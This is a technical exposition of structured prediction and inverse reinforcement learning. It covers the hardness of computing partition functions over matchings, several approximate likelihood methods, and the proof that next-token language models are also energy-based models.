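A spanning tree connects all the points of a graph without forming loops. In dependency parsing, the points are words and the tree links each word to the one it modifies. No recursion over a small set of states sums over these trees, but the matrix-tree theorem, a nineteenth-century result, does so with a determinant. For a triangle whose edges have exponentiated scores a, b and c, the sum over the three trees is ab + bc + ca. This equals the determinant of the matrix with rows (a + c, −a) and (−a, a + b), which is (a + c)(a + b) − a², because the subtraction cancels the a² in the product. For matchings, the 2026 theorem rules out this approach as well. Aaronson notes that any matrix whose determinant equals the permanent of M, and whose entries are linear in those of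 M (plus constants), must be larger than polynomial in size.

Graph cuts come from image segmentation, where every pixel is labelled "object" or "background". A labelling's score adds up how well each label fits its pixel and subtracts a penalty for each pair of neighbouring pixels with different labels. Taskar and colleagues use this model for their three-dimensional scans. Because the penalties are never negative, the best labelling corresponds to the cut with the lowest total weight that divides a network in two, which standard algorithms find quickly. If some neighbours got a bonus for having different labels, the search could become NP-hard as well, so its difficulty depends on the sign of the penalties as well as the shape of the output.

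A simple path visits no junction twice. When costs are non-negative, a search for the cheapest route can ignore this rule, because cutting out a loop never makes a route more expensive. But a sum over simple paths must leave out every route with a loop, so the algorithm has to track which junctions each route has visited, just as the matching MDP tracks used words. Maximum entropy IRL mostly avoids this difficulty by allowing routes to revisit junctions. If Z is finite, the soft values then follow from one linear equation per junction. The sum is therefore easier to compute in applications that don't need the rule against revisiting.

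### When the likelihood is the easy part

No row of the table combines an easy sum with a hard search. T log Z, computed with all scores divided by a temperature T, lies between the best score and the best score plus T log N, where N is the number of outputs. If the scores are whole numbers and T is below 1/log N, rounding T log Z down gives the best score exactly. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours of twenty cities, and log N is 38.6, so multiplying all the weights by 39 is enough. A program that could compute Z for any weights could therefore find the length of the shortest tour. It could then find the tour itself by forbidding one road at a time and checking whether the best score changed.

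For searching to be harder than summing, a model must get its probabilities another way, such as local normalisation. The probabilities of the possible next steps then add up to one at every step, and the probability of an output is the product of its steps' probabilities. Language models work this way. The probabilities of all outputs add up to one by construction, so there is no partition function to compute, and computing the probability of a given twenty-word sentence takes twenty evaluations. But if each word can depend on all the words before it, no two partial sentences share a state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ twenty-word sentences to search for the most probable one.

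This search is hard in general. For any logical formula with n true-or-false variables, we can build a model that generates n random bits, one per variable, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model stops there if the bits satisfy the formula and adds one more random bit if they don't. An output that satisfies the formula has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and any other has half that. The most probable output is therefore a solution whenever one exists, so finding it is NP-hard, even though computing the probability of a given output takes only n + 1 steps. The temperature argument doesn't apply here, because probabilities raised to the power 1/T no longer add up to one, and their sum may be hard to compute.

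For such models, maximum likelihood training takes little computation, but maximum margin training takes a lot because it has to search for a rival output in every round.

### Worst cases and exact answers

#P-hardness is about the worst case, and many applications never meet it. If each word can only pair with words at most two positions away, the state only has to record which of five nearby words are in use. That is at most 32 possibilities per position, so the sum takes time proportional to the length of the sentence.

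The hardness result is also limited to exact computation. In 2004 Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda published a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that approximates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries. For any ε > 0, its estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε with probability at least ¾, and taking the median of enough runs makes the probability of failure as small as desired. A 5 per cent error in Z changes log Z by only about 0.05, so the approximation would be accurate enough for most training.

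The method counts the matchings that use only permitted pairs by first permitting every pair, which gives n! matchings. It then lowers the weight of the forbidden pairs in small steps until matchings that use them add almost nothing to the total weight. At each step it samples matchings to estimate the factor by which the total has shrunk, and multiplying n! by all these factors gives an estimate of the count. For example, with three items on each side and one forbidden pair, two of the six matchings use that pair. Lowering the pair's weight from 1 to ½ shrinks the total from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. This is also the average new weight of a matching drawn at random from the six, so sampling can estimate the factor without computing either total.

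The samples come from a random walk that changes a matching slightly at each step. Between complete matchings, the walk has to pass through matchings that leave one item on each side unpaired. These can be exponentially more common than complete ones, so the method has to estimate weights that keep the walk from spending nearly all its time on them.

For years this method ran in polynomial time but was too slow to be practical. From 2008 until August 2026, the best running time for matrices of zeros and ones grew as n⁷(log n)⁴. *Faster FPRAS for the Permanent via Restricted Poincaré Inequalities and Coupled Flows* (Chen, Vigoda and Yang, 2026) then reduced the power of n to six. A month later, *An Õ(n³)-time FPRAS for the Permanent* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the running time to n³(log(n/ε))⁶/ε² for any matrix without negative entries.

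The power of n now matches the Hungarian algorithm's, but the other factors are large. Taking each formula at face value, with ε = 0.1 and no allowance for constant factors, the numbers of steps are:

| Items per side | Best matching (n³) | Exact sum (n2ⁿ⁻¹) | Approximate sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 34 | 39,000 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 6.3 × 10³¹ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

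Up to about 32 items, the exact sum takes fewer steps than the approximation. At 100 items, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would take a millisecond to find the best matching and three hours to approximate the sum. Training repeats the computation for every example in every round, so a thousand examples and a hundred rounds would take under two minutes with the Hungarian algorithm and over thirty years with the approximation. Constant factors could change these figures a lot, but probably not enough to close the gap.

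In *Variational Inference over Combinatorial Spaces*, Bouchard-Côté and Jordan attribute the limited use of such algorithms in machine learning to slow running times and restrictive assumptions about the scores. Sampling noise slows training further, because a reliable gradient needs many samples. For this reason, Fathony and colleagues consider likelihood training infeasible at twenty items, even with a method that draws exact samples of matchings in polynomial time.

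*A deterministic (1+ε)ⁿ approximation for the permanent of a nonnegative matrix* (Dong and Jain, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method that uses no randomness, but its guaranteed approximation factor grows with n. With ε = 0.1 and twenty words, the estimate could be up to 6.7 times too large, an error of 1.9 in log Z, or about 0.1 per word. Whether a deterministic method can match the accuracy of the randomised one is still an open problem.

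Summing may be easier when one matching is much more probable than the others. *Fast Algorithms for Permanents of Permutationally-Dominant Matrices* (2026) gives a randomised approximation that takes about n²/ε² steps when, roughly, each of one matching's entries is larger than the rest of its row combined. The three-word matrix meets this condition, since e is more than 1 + 1. Training often moves the weights towards meeting it, but usually starts with weights near zero, where all matchings are about equally probable and the condition fails.

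## Approximating the likelihood

Likelihood training needs log Z to evaluate the loss and the expected feature counts E[f] to update the weights. When these are too hard to compute, a trainer can replace them with something easier. The replacements introduce bias, which remains however many random runs the trainer averages over, and variance, which is random error that averaging reduces.

### Summing over the best outputs

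The simplest replacement for Z is a sum over the k highest-scoring outputs, plus the demonstration if it isn't among them. Many dynamic programmes can find the k highest-scoring outputs by storing the k best partial outputs for each state instead of one. Each update then requires one k-best search and a sum over these outputs.

The sum over the list leaves out only positive terms, so it always underestimates Z. The size of the error depends on how much of the probability the list covers. In the twenty-stage journey with cost weights (1, 2), the 211 best routes are those with at most two muddy edges. They have only 6.5 per cent of the probability and average 1.7 muddy edges, compared with 5.4 over all routes. With cost weights (10, 20), the single best route has 99.9 per cent of the probability, so a short list is enough. The approximation therefore tends to be worst early in training, when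 the weights are small.

*Joint Learning of Energy-based Models and their Partition Function* (Sander, Roulet and colleagues, 2025) objects to k-best searches because the k needed for training can be arbitrarily large. It also gives permutations as a case with no such search, though Murty published one for matchings in 1968.

### Pseudolikelihood

Pseudolikelihood, which Besag proposed in the 1970s, replaces the probability of the whole output with a product of conditional probabilities, one for each part given all the others:

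P(yᵢ | the other parts, x) = exp(score of y) / Σ exp(score of y with another value for yᵢ)

The sum covers every possible value of yᵢ, including the current one. Z cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. For five words with ten possible labels each, an update needs 50 scores instead of 100,000 and involves no randomness. Each factor is an ordinary classifier. *Deep Dependency Networks and Advanced Inference Schemes for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) describes a popular method of this kind that finds which variables depend on each other by fitting a logistic regression for each variable, with all the others as inputs.

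If the model is correct, pseudolikelihood finds the right weights given enough data. Otherwise, the trained model can rely too heavily on neighbouring parts of the output. In word labelling, for example, the model is trained to predict each word's label using the correct labels of the neighbouring words. If neighbours nearly always have the same label, the model can do well in training while mostly ignoring the word itself, but the neighbours' correct labels are not available at prediction time.

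Plain pseudolikelihood can't learn the weights for matchings. Once 19 of 20 pairs are fixed, the last pair is too, so every conditional probability is 1 whatever the weights. Training has to free two pairs at a time and compare the demonstration with the matching that swaps their partners, which gives 190 comparisons for 20 words. In the three-word example, a swap lowers the score from 3 to 1, so each comparison gives the demonstration a probability of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. The two matchings that change all three pairs are left out of the comparisons.

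### Markov chains and contrastive divergence

A trainer can also estimate E[f] by averaging the feature counts of outputs sampled from the model. A Markov chain produces these samples by making small random changes. For matchings, the chain could propose swapping the partners of two random words. It accepts any swap that doesn't lower the score, and accepts one that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d). Each step uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels again. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each matching in proportion to its probability.

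But that can take a very long time, especially if good outputs are separated by bad ones. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, starts the chain at the demonstration and stops after a few steps. The sample then tends to resemble the demonstration too closely, which biases the gradient. In the three-word example, with the identity as the demonstration, the average gradient for the number of words in the same position is:

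| Steps of the chain | Expected words in the same position | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| No limit (exact) | 2.26 | 0.74 |

According to Sander and colleagues, this bias can harm training, and methods that remove it usually increase the variance a lot. Each kind of output also needs a chain designed for it. *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025) takes the proposed changes from local search heuristics, which already exist for many routing and scheduling problems. *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling* (2022) trains a sampler alongside the score, so that the chain can make large jumps between good outputs instead of crossing the bad ones step by step.

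### The Bethe approximation

Variational methods turn the sum over outputs into an optimisation problem, in which log Z is the maximum of expected score plus entropy over all distributions on outputs. The expected score depends only on the probabilities of the parts, which form a table of 400 numbers when matching twenty words to twenty words, but the entropy depends on the probabilities of all 20! matchings.

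The Bethe approximation, which comes from statistical physics, replaces the entropy with a formula that uses only the part probabilities. For a matching in which word i pairs with word j with probability τᵢⱼ, the formula is

−Σ τᵢⱼ log τᵢⱼ + Σ (1 − τᵢⱼ) log(1 − τᵢⱼ)

The approximation is exact when the dependencies between parts form a tree. Otherwise it is biased but has no variance. Loopy belief propagation is a common way to look for the best part probabilities.

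For matchings, the Bethe estimate of Z never exceeds the true value. In the three-word example, the expected score plus the approximate entropy is largest when the identity has probability 1, so the Bethe estimate is e³ ≈ 20.1, while the true value is 30.2. If the identity is the demonstration, the gradient is then zero and unregularised training would stop, although the true probability of the identity is only 0.66. Training would already stop once the score of a same-position pair reached log 2 ≈ 0.69.

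Repeating this optimisation before every change to the weights is slow. Tang, Ruozzi and colleagues (2015), in *Bethe Learning of Conditional Random Fields via MAP Decoding*, avoid the inner loop. With the usual regularisation term, the best weights for a given table τ have a simple formula, which leaves a single convex problem in τ. They solve it with the Frank-Wolfe method, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation. Maximising a linear function of the part probabilities is just best-output search:

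1. Give each training example a table τ of part probabilities, initially uniform.
2. Set the weights to the observed feature counts minus the expected counts under τ, summed over the examples and divided by λ.
3. Score each part with these weights, add the derivative of the approximate entropy, and run the usual search.
4. Move τ a fraction 2/(t + 2) of the way towards the output found, where t is the number of the round.
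5. Go back to line 2 until the weights settle.

Each round requires one search per example, as in maximum margin training. Another version updates one random example at a time. Without the entropy term, the method is essentially Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, with τ as the mixture.

Tang and colleagues compared Bethe and exact training on synthetic matchings of ten items, which are small enough for exact training. The data were nearly as probable under the Bethe weights as under the exact ones. Their data contained many different matchings, unlike the single demonstration above, so training was less likely to push a matching's probability to 1. They also trained a model to mark the horses in photographs of 10,000 to 40,000 pixels. A rival method that runs a fixed number of belief propagation steps per update took 9.2 minutes for its first update. In about that time, their method made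 60 passes through the training set and could separate most of the horse from its background in the test photograph they show.

Bouchard-Côté and Jordan approximate the sum over matchings by splitting the rule that each word has at most one partner into two parts. If the rule applies only to words of the first sentence, their choices are independent and the sum is easy to compute. The same is true if it applies only to words of the second. Their algorithm passes messages between these two sums until they give roughly the same result for each pair of words, and each pass takes time proportional to n².

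*Amortized Bethe Free Energy Minimization for Learning MRFs* (Wiseman and Kim, 2019) trains a neural network to output the part probabilities directly. This needs no sampling, and computation grows about linearly with the number of terms in the score. The method was faster than loopy belief propagation, but either the score or the network is trained to minimize the objective while the other is trained to maximize it, so training has to look for a saddle point rather than a minimum.

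### Adding noise and searching

Perturbation methods add random noise to the scores, run best-output search, and treat the winner as a sample. Hazan and Jaakkola (2012), in *On the Partition Function and Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations*, explain when this is exact. Suppose every complete output gets its own independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, shifted to have a mean of zero. The probability that the noise is at most t is then

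F(t) = exp(−exp(−(t + c)))

where c ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The best noisy score is at most t if every output's noisy score is, so its distribution is the product of F(t − score(y)) over all outputs. Multiplying the outer exponentials adds up their exponents:

exp(−exp(−(t + c)) × Σ exp(score(y))) = F(t − log Z)

The best noisy score therefore has the same distribution as the noise, shifted by log Z, and its average is log Z. The output with the best noisy score is an exact sample from the CRF. *On Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution with Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations* (2013) gives the variance of the best noisy score as π²/6, whatever the number of outputs. Averaging the best noisy scores from 100 searches would therefore estimate log Z with a typical error of about 0.13.

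Unfortunately, this takes a separate random number for each of the n! matchings. In practice, trainers add noise to the parts, which leaves the search as easy as before. An output's noise is then a sum over its parts, so it has the wrong distribution, and outputs that share parts also share noise. For two-word sentences with a score of 1 for each same-position pair, the two kinds of noise give:

| Independent noise on | Probability of the identity | Average best score |
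| --- | --- | --- |
| Each matching (exact) | 0.881 | 2.13 (= log Z) |
| Each pair | 0.794 | 2.31 |

Hazan and Jaakkola prove that when Gumbel noise is added to each part's score, the average best score is at least log Z. According to Shpakova and colleagues, the two are equal when the score is a sum of functions of single variables, as when a program labels each word independently.

Training can minimise the best noisy score, averaged over the noise, minus the demonstration's score. This objective is convex and smooth, and its gradient is the average feature counts of the candidates with the best noisy scores minus the feature counts of the demonstration. Each noise sample requires one search. In tests on 10 × 10 grids, Hazan and Jaakkola computed their upper bound on log Z from 100 searches and got very similar results from 10.

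The noise and the search can also define their own model instead of approximating the CRF. Tarlow and colleagues take this approach, which gives exact samples without a Markov chain. But the probability of an output is then the total probability of the noise values that make the search return it, which is usually intractable too. Tarlow and colleagues therefore sample noise values that make the search return the demonstration, then adjust the weights to make those values more probable.

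### Fenchel-Young losses

Training on noisy searches doesn't actually require anyone to compute the probability of an output, and Fenchel-Young losses explain why. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, start from a prediction rule and derive a loss from it. Let θ be the vector of part scores and μ a vector of how often each part occurs. For a single output, the entries of μ are 0 or 1, and for an average over several outputs they can be fractions. The rule chooses the average that maximises θ · μ − Ω(μ), where Ω is a penalty on the prediction. The loss is

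max over μ of [θ · μ − Ω(μ)] + Ω(μ*) − θ · μ*

where μ* is the demonstration. This is never negative, because μ* is one of the candidates. Its gradient with respect to θ is the prediction minus μ*, the same form as the perceptron, maximum margin and CRF updates. These differ only in Ω:

| Penalty Ω(μ) | Loss | What an update needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Structured perceptron | Best-output search |
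| −L(μ), if the loss L splits over parts | Structured hinge | Loss-augmented search |
| Minus the largest entropy of any distribution with average μ | CRF | Expected feature counts |
| ½‖μ‖² | SparseMAP | A short series of searches |
| Implied by the choice of noise | Perturbed | One search per noise sample |

Subtracting L(μ) from any of the last three penalties gives a smoothed version of the maximum margin objective.

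*Online Structured Prediction with Fenchel–Young Losses and Improved Surrogate Regret* (2024) notes that the difficulty of computing CRF expectations motivated *SparseMAP* (2018). SparseMAP uses a penalty that spreads the prediction over a few outputs and gives all the others a probability of exactly zero. The CRF loss never reaches zero, but *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) shows that the SparseMAP loss has a margin, like the hinge loss, so it reaches zero once the demonstration scores far enough above the other outputs.

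*Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020) adds the last row of the table by showing that the noise defines a penalty, which the trainer never has to write down. Subtracting the demonstration from the result of a single noisy search gives a biased estimate of the CRF gradient, but an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the convex loss defined by this penalty. If the aim is good predictions and not CRF probabilities, the bias may not matter. The method suits problems where searching for the best output is fast but summing over all outputs is difficult. *Differentiable Clustering with Perturbed Spanning Forests* (2023) uses it to learn clusterings, and *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) to learn schedules for repairing a power network.

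### Guided cost learning

In IRL, a robot may have continuous states and unknown transition rules, so a program can neither list the trajectories nor run the soft value recursion. It can still try a policy and record what happens. Guided cost learning, a method for maximum entropy IRL, estimates Z from such trials by importance sampling. If a policy produces trajectory ζ with probability q(ζ) and R(ζ) is the trajectory's total reward, then

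Z = average of exp(R(ζ)) / q(ζ) over trajectories from the policy

This holds for any policy that can produce every trajectory, but a poor policy gives an estimate with very high variance. For the three routes with cost weights (1, 1), Z is 0.0864. Suppose the policy takes P2 once in a hundred trips and splits the rest equally between P1 and P3. A trip by P1 or P3 contributes 0.037 to the average, and a trip by P2 contributes 4.98. About nine out of ten batches of ten trips would contain no P2 and give an estimate of 0.037. Taking the logarithm adds a bias, because the log of a noisy average is too low on average.

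If q(ζ) is proportional to exp(R(ζ)), every trajectory contributes Z and the estimate has zero variance. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between updating the reward and training the policy to maximise reward plus entropy, which moves q towards this distribution. Each update requires a batch of trial runs and some reinforcement learning, but not a full solution of the MDP.

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes a further safeguard, mixing the demonstrations into the samples. Training raises the rewards of demonstrated trajectories, so the estimate would suffer if the policy missed them. This wouldn't help with P2 above, which has a high score but isn't among the demonstrations.

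They also prove that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of adversarial training. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Suppose that the generator is the policy, the real data are the demonstrations, and the discriminator gives a trajectory this probability of being a demonstration:

D(ζ) = (exp(R(ζ)) / Z) / (exp(R(ζ)) / Z + q(ζ))

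The log odds are R(ζ) − log Z − log q(ζ), so the discriminator is a logistic classifier with −log Z as its constant term. The proof has three steps:

- Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives the importance-sampling estimate of Z from an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples.
- At that Z, the gradient for the reward weights is the same as in maximum entropy IRL, with importance sampling supplying the expected feature counts.
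- The generator's loss is minus the average log odds of its own samples, which equals log Z minus the policy's average reward and its entropy. Minimising it is the policy training of guided cost learning.

The equivalence requires a policy with a computable q(ζ). Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning uses an unrestricted discriminator without q. It still produces a policy, but Finn and colleagues point out that the reward cannot be recovered from the discriminator, so the method is less useful for IRL.

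### Soft values from economics

Economists met the same problem earlier. In the 1980s, Rust modelled an agent whose choices depend partly on "shocks", one for each available action, that the researcher can't see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) compares the training gradients and shows that this is the model of maximum entropy IRL if the shocks have a Gumbel distribution.

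Although the shocks are independent noise on the parts, here they give exactly the right probabilities. The agent knows the shocks for its current choice but only the distribution of later ones, so it plans with their average effect, which is the soft value function. A perturbed search optimizes with all the noise known in advance, so it can exploit that noise. In the two-word example, choosing partners one word at a time gives an average best score of 2.13, which is log Z, while choosing with all the noise known in advance gives 2.31.

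Rust's algorithm recomputes the soft values after every change to the weights. Hotz and Miller avoided this in 1993 with the conditional choice probability method. It first estimates the expert's policy π̂ directly from the data, for example by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. It then replaces the optimal soft values with those of π̂:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of [Q(s′, a′) − log π̂(a′ | s′)]

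The average is over the next state s′ and the next action a′ under π̂. The learner's own policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Because π̂ doesn't change, the program can calculate in advance how often π̂ visits each state, and each update needs only a matrix multiplication. SCIRL uses the same shortcut for maximum margin training.

Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm repeats this, using the learned policy as the next π̂. It usually settles in fewer than ten rounds, and if the first estimate is close enough to the truth, it converges to Rust's solution. (It has little to do with Besag's pseudolikelihood.)

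Sanghvi and colleagues timed the three methods on a 64 × 64 grid. Training took about 10,700 seconds with exact soft values, 341 with nested pseudo-likelihood and 104 with conditional choice probabilities. With plenty of demonstrations, all three performed about equally well. With few, the two approximations did much worse than exact training on a grid of paths and obstacles. Exact training only needs enough trajectories to show that the expert avoids obstacles, and a handful will do, but the approximations need π̂ to be accurate in each state.

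### Learning the partition function

Another option is to learn log Z along with the weights. When a model has no input, Z is a single number for any given weights, and *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-Normalising the Likelihood* adds one trainable parameter for it. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) points out that an estimate of such a Z can be reused with new data. In structured prediction, Z(x) differs for each sentence or map, so one number is not enough.

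Sander and colleagues train a second model t(x) to predict log Z(x). They use the identity

log Z(x) = min over t of [t + Z(x)e^(−t) − 1]

The derivative with respect to t is 1 − Z(x)e^(−t), which is zero at t = log Z(x). The training loss for a demonstration y* is therefore

t(x) + Z(x)e^(−t(x)) − 1 − score(x, y*)

and the trainer minimises it over both the score and t. For any t(x), this is at least the true likelihood loss. Z(x) no longer appears inside a logarithm, so a random estimate of it gives an unbiased gradient. The trainer can draw outputs uniformly, average their exponentiated scores and multiply by the number of outputs. Each update costs one score per sampled output, with no search and no sampling from the model itself.

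If t can be any continuous function of x, minimising this loss gives the exact maximum likelihood solution. For a fixed training set, using a separate value of t for each example gives the same solution. With linear scores, the problem is jointly convex in the weights and these values, even for matchings.

The drawback of uniform sampling is that the estimate of Z can have high variance. On the twenty-stage journey with cost weights (10, 20), nearly all of Z comes from a single route, which uniform sampling would find about once in a million draws. Until it found that route, the estimate would be far too low. Sander and colleagues allow other sampling distributions, but their experiments use the uniform one.

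In tests on assigning several labels to one item, the learned t(x) closely followed the true log Z(x) on inputs it had not seen. On a dataset with 174 labels, training approached exact maximum likelihood as the number of samples grew. The F1 results are weaker evidence of the approximation's quality. On the Yeast dataset, a neural network that scores each label separately had an F1 of 65.0 with this method and 60.7 with exact likelihood. This gain must come from something other than a close approximation, and Sander and colleagues suggest that the sampling noise acts as regularisation.

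They also predicted rankings, which are permutations and so have the same #P-hard sum as matchings. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true rankings, multiplied by 100, for a neural network that scores each pairing of a label with a position:

| Dataset | Learned log Z | Markov chain | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorship | 90.8 | 89.7 | 78.5 |
| Glass | 85.4 | 80.2 | 71.7 |
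| Iris | 98.5 | 97.8 | 43.0 |
| Vehicle | 86.4 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| Vowel | 65.2 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Wine | 92.0 | 92.0 | 83.3 |

The adversarial method trains a generator against the score, much as guided cost learning does, and its gradients are noisy. Most of the test problems are tiny. Iris, for example, has three labels and therefore six rankings, which a program could add up directly. Vowel is the most informative test because it has 11 labels and about 40 million rankings, and the learned partition function has its largest lead over the Markov chain there.

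Similar methods have since appeared for other models. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes AmorLIP, which matches images with captions and trains a model to predict the partition function for each input. CLIP, an older system for the same task, estimates the partition function from the other examples in the training batch, which introduces bias when batches are small.

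## Normalising one step at a time

Local normalisation, which language models use, avoids the sum over complete outputs. In each state s, the model gives every available action a score q(s, a) and normalises over those actions only:

π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, a))

The likelihood loss of a demonstration then involves only the states that the demonstration passes through:

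−log P(y*) = [V(s₁) − q(s₁, a₁)] + … + [V(sₙ) − q(sₙ, aₙ)]

For a twenty-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this takes a million scores, compared with about 10⁹⁴ for the partition function.

Each step is now an ordinary classification problem, with the state as the input and the demonstrated action as the correct label. For language models, this is next-token prediction. Roboticists call it behavioural cloning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with IRL because it copies the behaviour without looking for its objective. One of the paper's examples is ALVINN, a 1988 neural network with one hidden layer of five units, which learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

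### Policy matching

Policy matching, one of the five IRL algorithms that Neu and Szepesvári compare, also fits the probability of each step, but it gets the scores from a planner. For the current reward weights, the planner computes the total reward of taking each action and acting optimally afterwards. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(β × this total), where β sets how strongly the policy favours the best action. Training minimises the squared difference between these probabilities and the expert's choices in the states the expert visited.

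In the parsing example, splitting off the verb was better than splitting off "at first sight" by 0.92. With β = 1 and only these two actions, the policy splits off the verb with probability 0.72. The treebank tree has the verb split off, so the target probability is 1 and the squared error is about 0.16. Updating the weights requires the gradient of each total, which is the feature counts of the action and its best continuation. Policy matching therefore needs best-output search but no sum over outputs. But its loss isn't convex, so training can get stuck.

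The choice of step score makes a large difference. Suppose that all three routes on the earlier map begin with a paved edge. P1 and P3 share theirs, which leads to a fork, and P3's muddy edge comes last. The probability of P2 is then:

| Score of a step | Cost weights (1, 1) | Cost weights (1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of that step alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward plus best continuation (policy matching, β = 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
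| Reward plus soft value (maximum entropy IRL) | 0.58 | 0.21 |

### Label bias

In the first row of the table, P2 would still have a probability of one half if the penalty for mud were 100. Both roads out of the start are paved, so they get equal scores and a probability of one half each. After that, there is only one way forward on P2, and normalising over a single action gives it a probability of 1 whatever its score.

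Lafferty and colleagues called this problem label bias, and it was a large part of their case for conditional random fields (CRFs). They describe a model that reads a word letter by letter to tell "rib" from "rob". It must choose a branch at the "r", which the words share. Each branch then has only one next state, so the second letter can't change the result. On noisy data of this kind, the locally normalised model had an error rate of 42 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for a CRF with the same structure.

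The usual reply is that the problem arises because the model scores each step using only part of the input. If the first decision can depend on all three letters, the model can choose the right branch at that step. A language model receives its entire prompt before it generates anything, so no later input is left out of its scores. But its score for the first token still has to account for every possible continuation.

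### What a next-token score contains

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) work out exactly what that allowance is for sequences that have a maximum length and finish with an end marker. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. An energy-based model uses the CRF formula with any function as the score of a whole sequence.

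Start from any next-token scores q. The log probability of a sequence is

[q(s₁, a₁) − V(s₁)] + [q(s₂, a₂) − V(s₂)] + … + [q(sₙ, aₙ) − V(sₙ)]

Now move each V one bracket to the left, so that V(s₂) joins q(s₁, a₁), V(s₃) joins q(s₂, a₂), and so on. If s′ is the state that follows action a, this amounts to defining a reward

r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(s′)

with V(s′) = 0 after the end marker. The log probability becomes

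r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ) − V(s₁)

The rewards add up to a score for the whole sequence, and V(s₁) is the same for every sequence. Since the probabilities add up to one, V(s₁) must be log Z. The next-token model is therefore also an energy-based model, with r as its reward.

Rearranging the definition gives

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

A next-token score q(s, a) is the immediate reward r(s, a) plus the soft value V of everything that could follow. Substituting this into V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, a)) gives the soft value recursion from maximum entropy IRL. The mapping between q and r is a bijection because each q gives exactly one r, and each r gives exactly one q, which can be found by working backwards from the end of the sequence.

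On the map with cost weights (1, 1), the soft value at the fork is log(e⁻³ + e⁻³) = −2.31. The edge to the fork has a score of −1 − 2.31 = −3.31, and the first edge of P2 has a score of −1 − 2 = −3. Normalising these two scores gives probabilities of 0.424 and 0.576. The 0.424 is divided equally between P1 and P3, so all three routes have the same probabilities as in the global model.

Even with the right probabilities, taking the most probable step each time may not produce the most probable output. With cost weights (1, 1.45), P2 costs 3.9 and is the most probable route, with a probability of 40 per cent. But P1 and P3 have a combined probability of 60 per cent, so a greedy driver heads for the fork and ends up on P1, which costs 4.

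### The same minimum, at different costs

For every reward function r, some q gives the same probabilities, and vice versa. The two kinds of model can therefore reach the same minimum likelihood loss, as long as q and r can be any functions. Someone training a next-token model doesn't have to convert r into q, because the q that best fits the data already includes the soft values.

Blondel and colleagues checked this on sequences short enough to sum over exactly. They used a vocabulary of eight tokens with length four, which gives 4,096 sequences, and a vocabulary of four tokens with length eight, which gives 65,536. The autoregressive model was a small Transformer that took only earlier tokens as input. The energy-based model was a similar Transformer that took the whole sequence and returned a single score. Both converged to the same loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training.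 The autoregressive model's next-token scores also approached those computed by applying the mapping to the trained energy-based model. But when the data had nearly all the probability on one sequence, the probabilities converged and the scores didn't, because very different scores can then give almost the same probabilities.

The test data came from artificial distributions with none of the structure of language. The experiment confirms the theorem, but it gives little evidence of how close a large language model gets to the minimum.

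Explicit conversion takes far more computation in one direction than in the other. With a vocabulary of K tokens and sequences of length T, computing a sequence's reward from the next-token scores takes about KT operations. Converting rewards into next-token scores takes about Kᵀ, because the first score depends on every possible continuation and, unlike in a chain CRF, no two prefixes lead to the same state.

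The conversion matters when fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning. The usual objective rewards good answers and penalises divergence from the original model. Its ideal solution is an energy-based model in which each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times its exponentiated reward. This model is hard to sample from, so the trainer fits a next-token model to it. Blondel and colleagues prove that, for a text of T tokens, the divergence between the two is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score. The bound is weak for long texts, reaching 20 for 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01.

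### The version with a maximum

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already linked the two kinds of solution by a bijection, for experts who act optimally. Their inverse mapping has a maximum in place of the soft value. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, it is

r(s, a) = q(s, a) − max q(s′, b)

where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. Adding up these rewards along a trajectory gives the best score at the start, minus the amount by which each chosen action falls short of the best one available. A trajectory that always takes the top-scoring action loses nothing, so it is optimal. Any classifier trained to imitate an expert therefore comes with a reward that makes its own greedy choices optimal.

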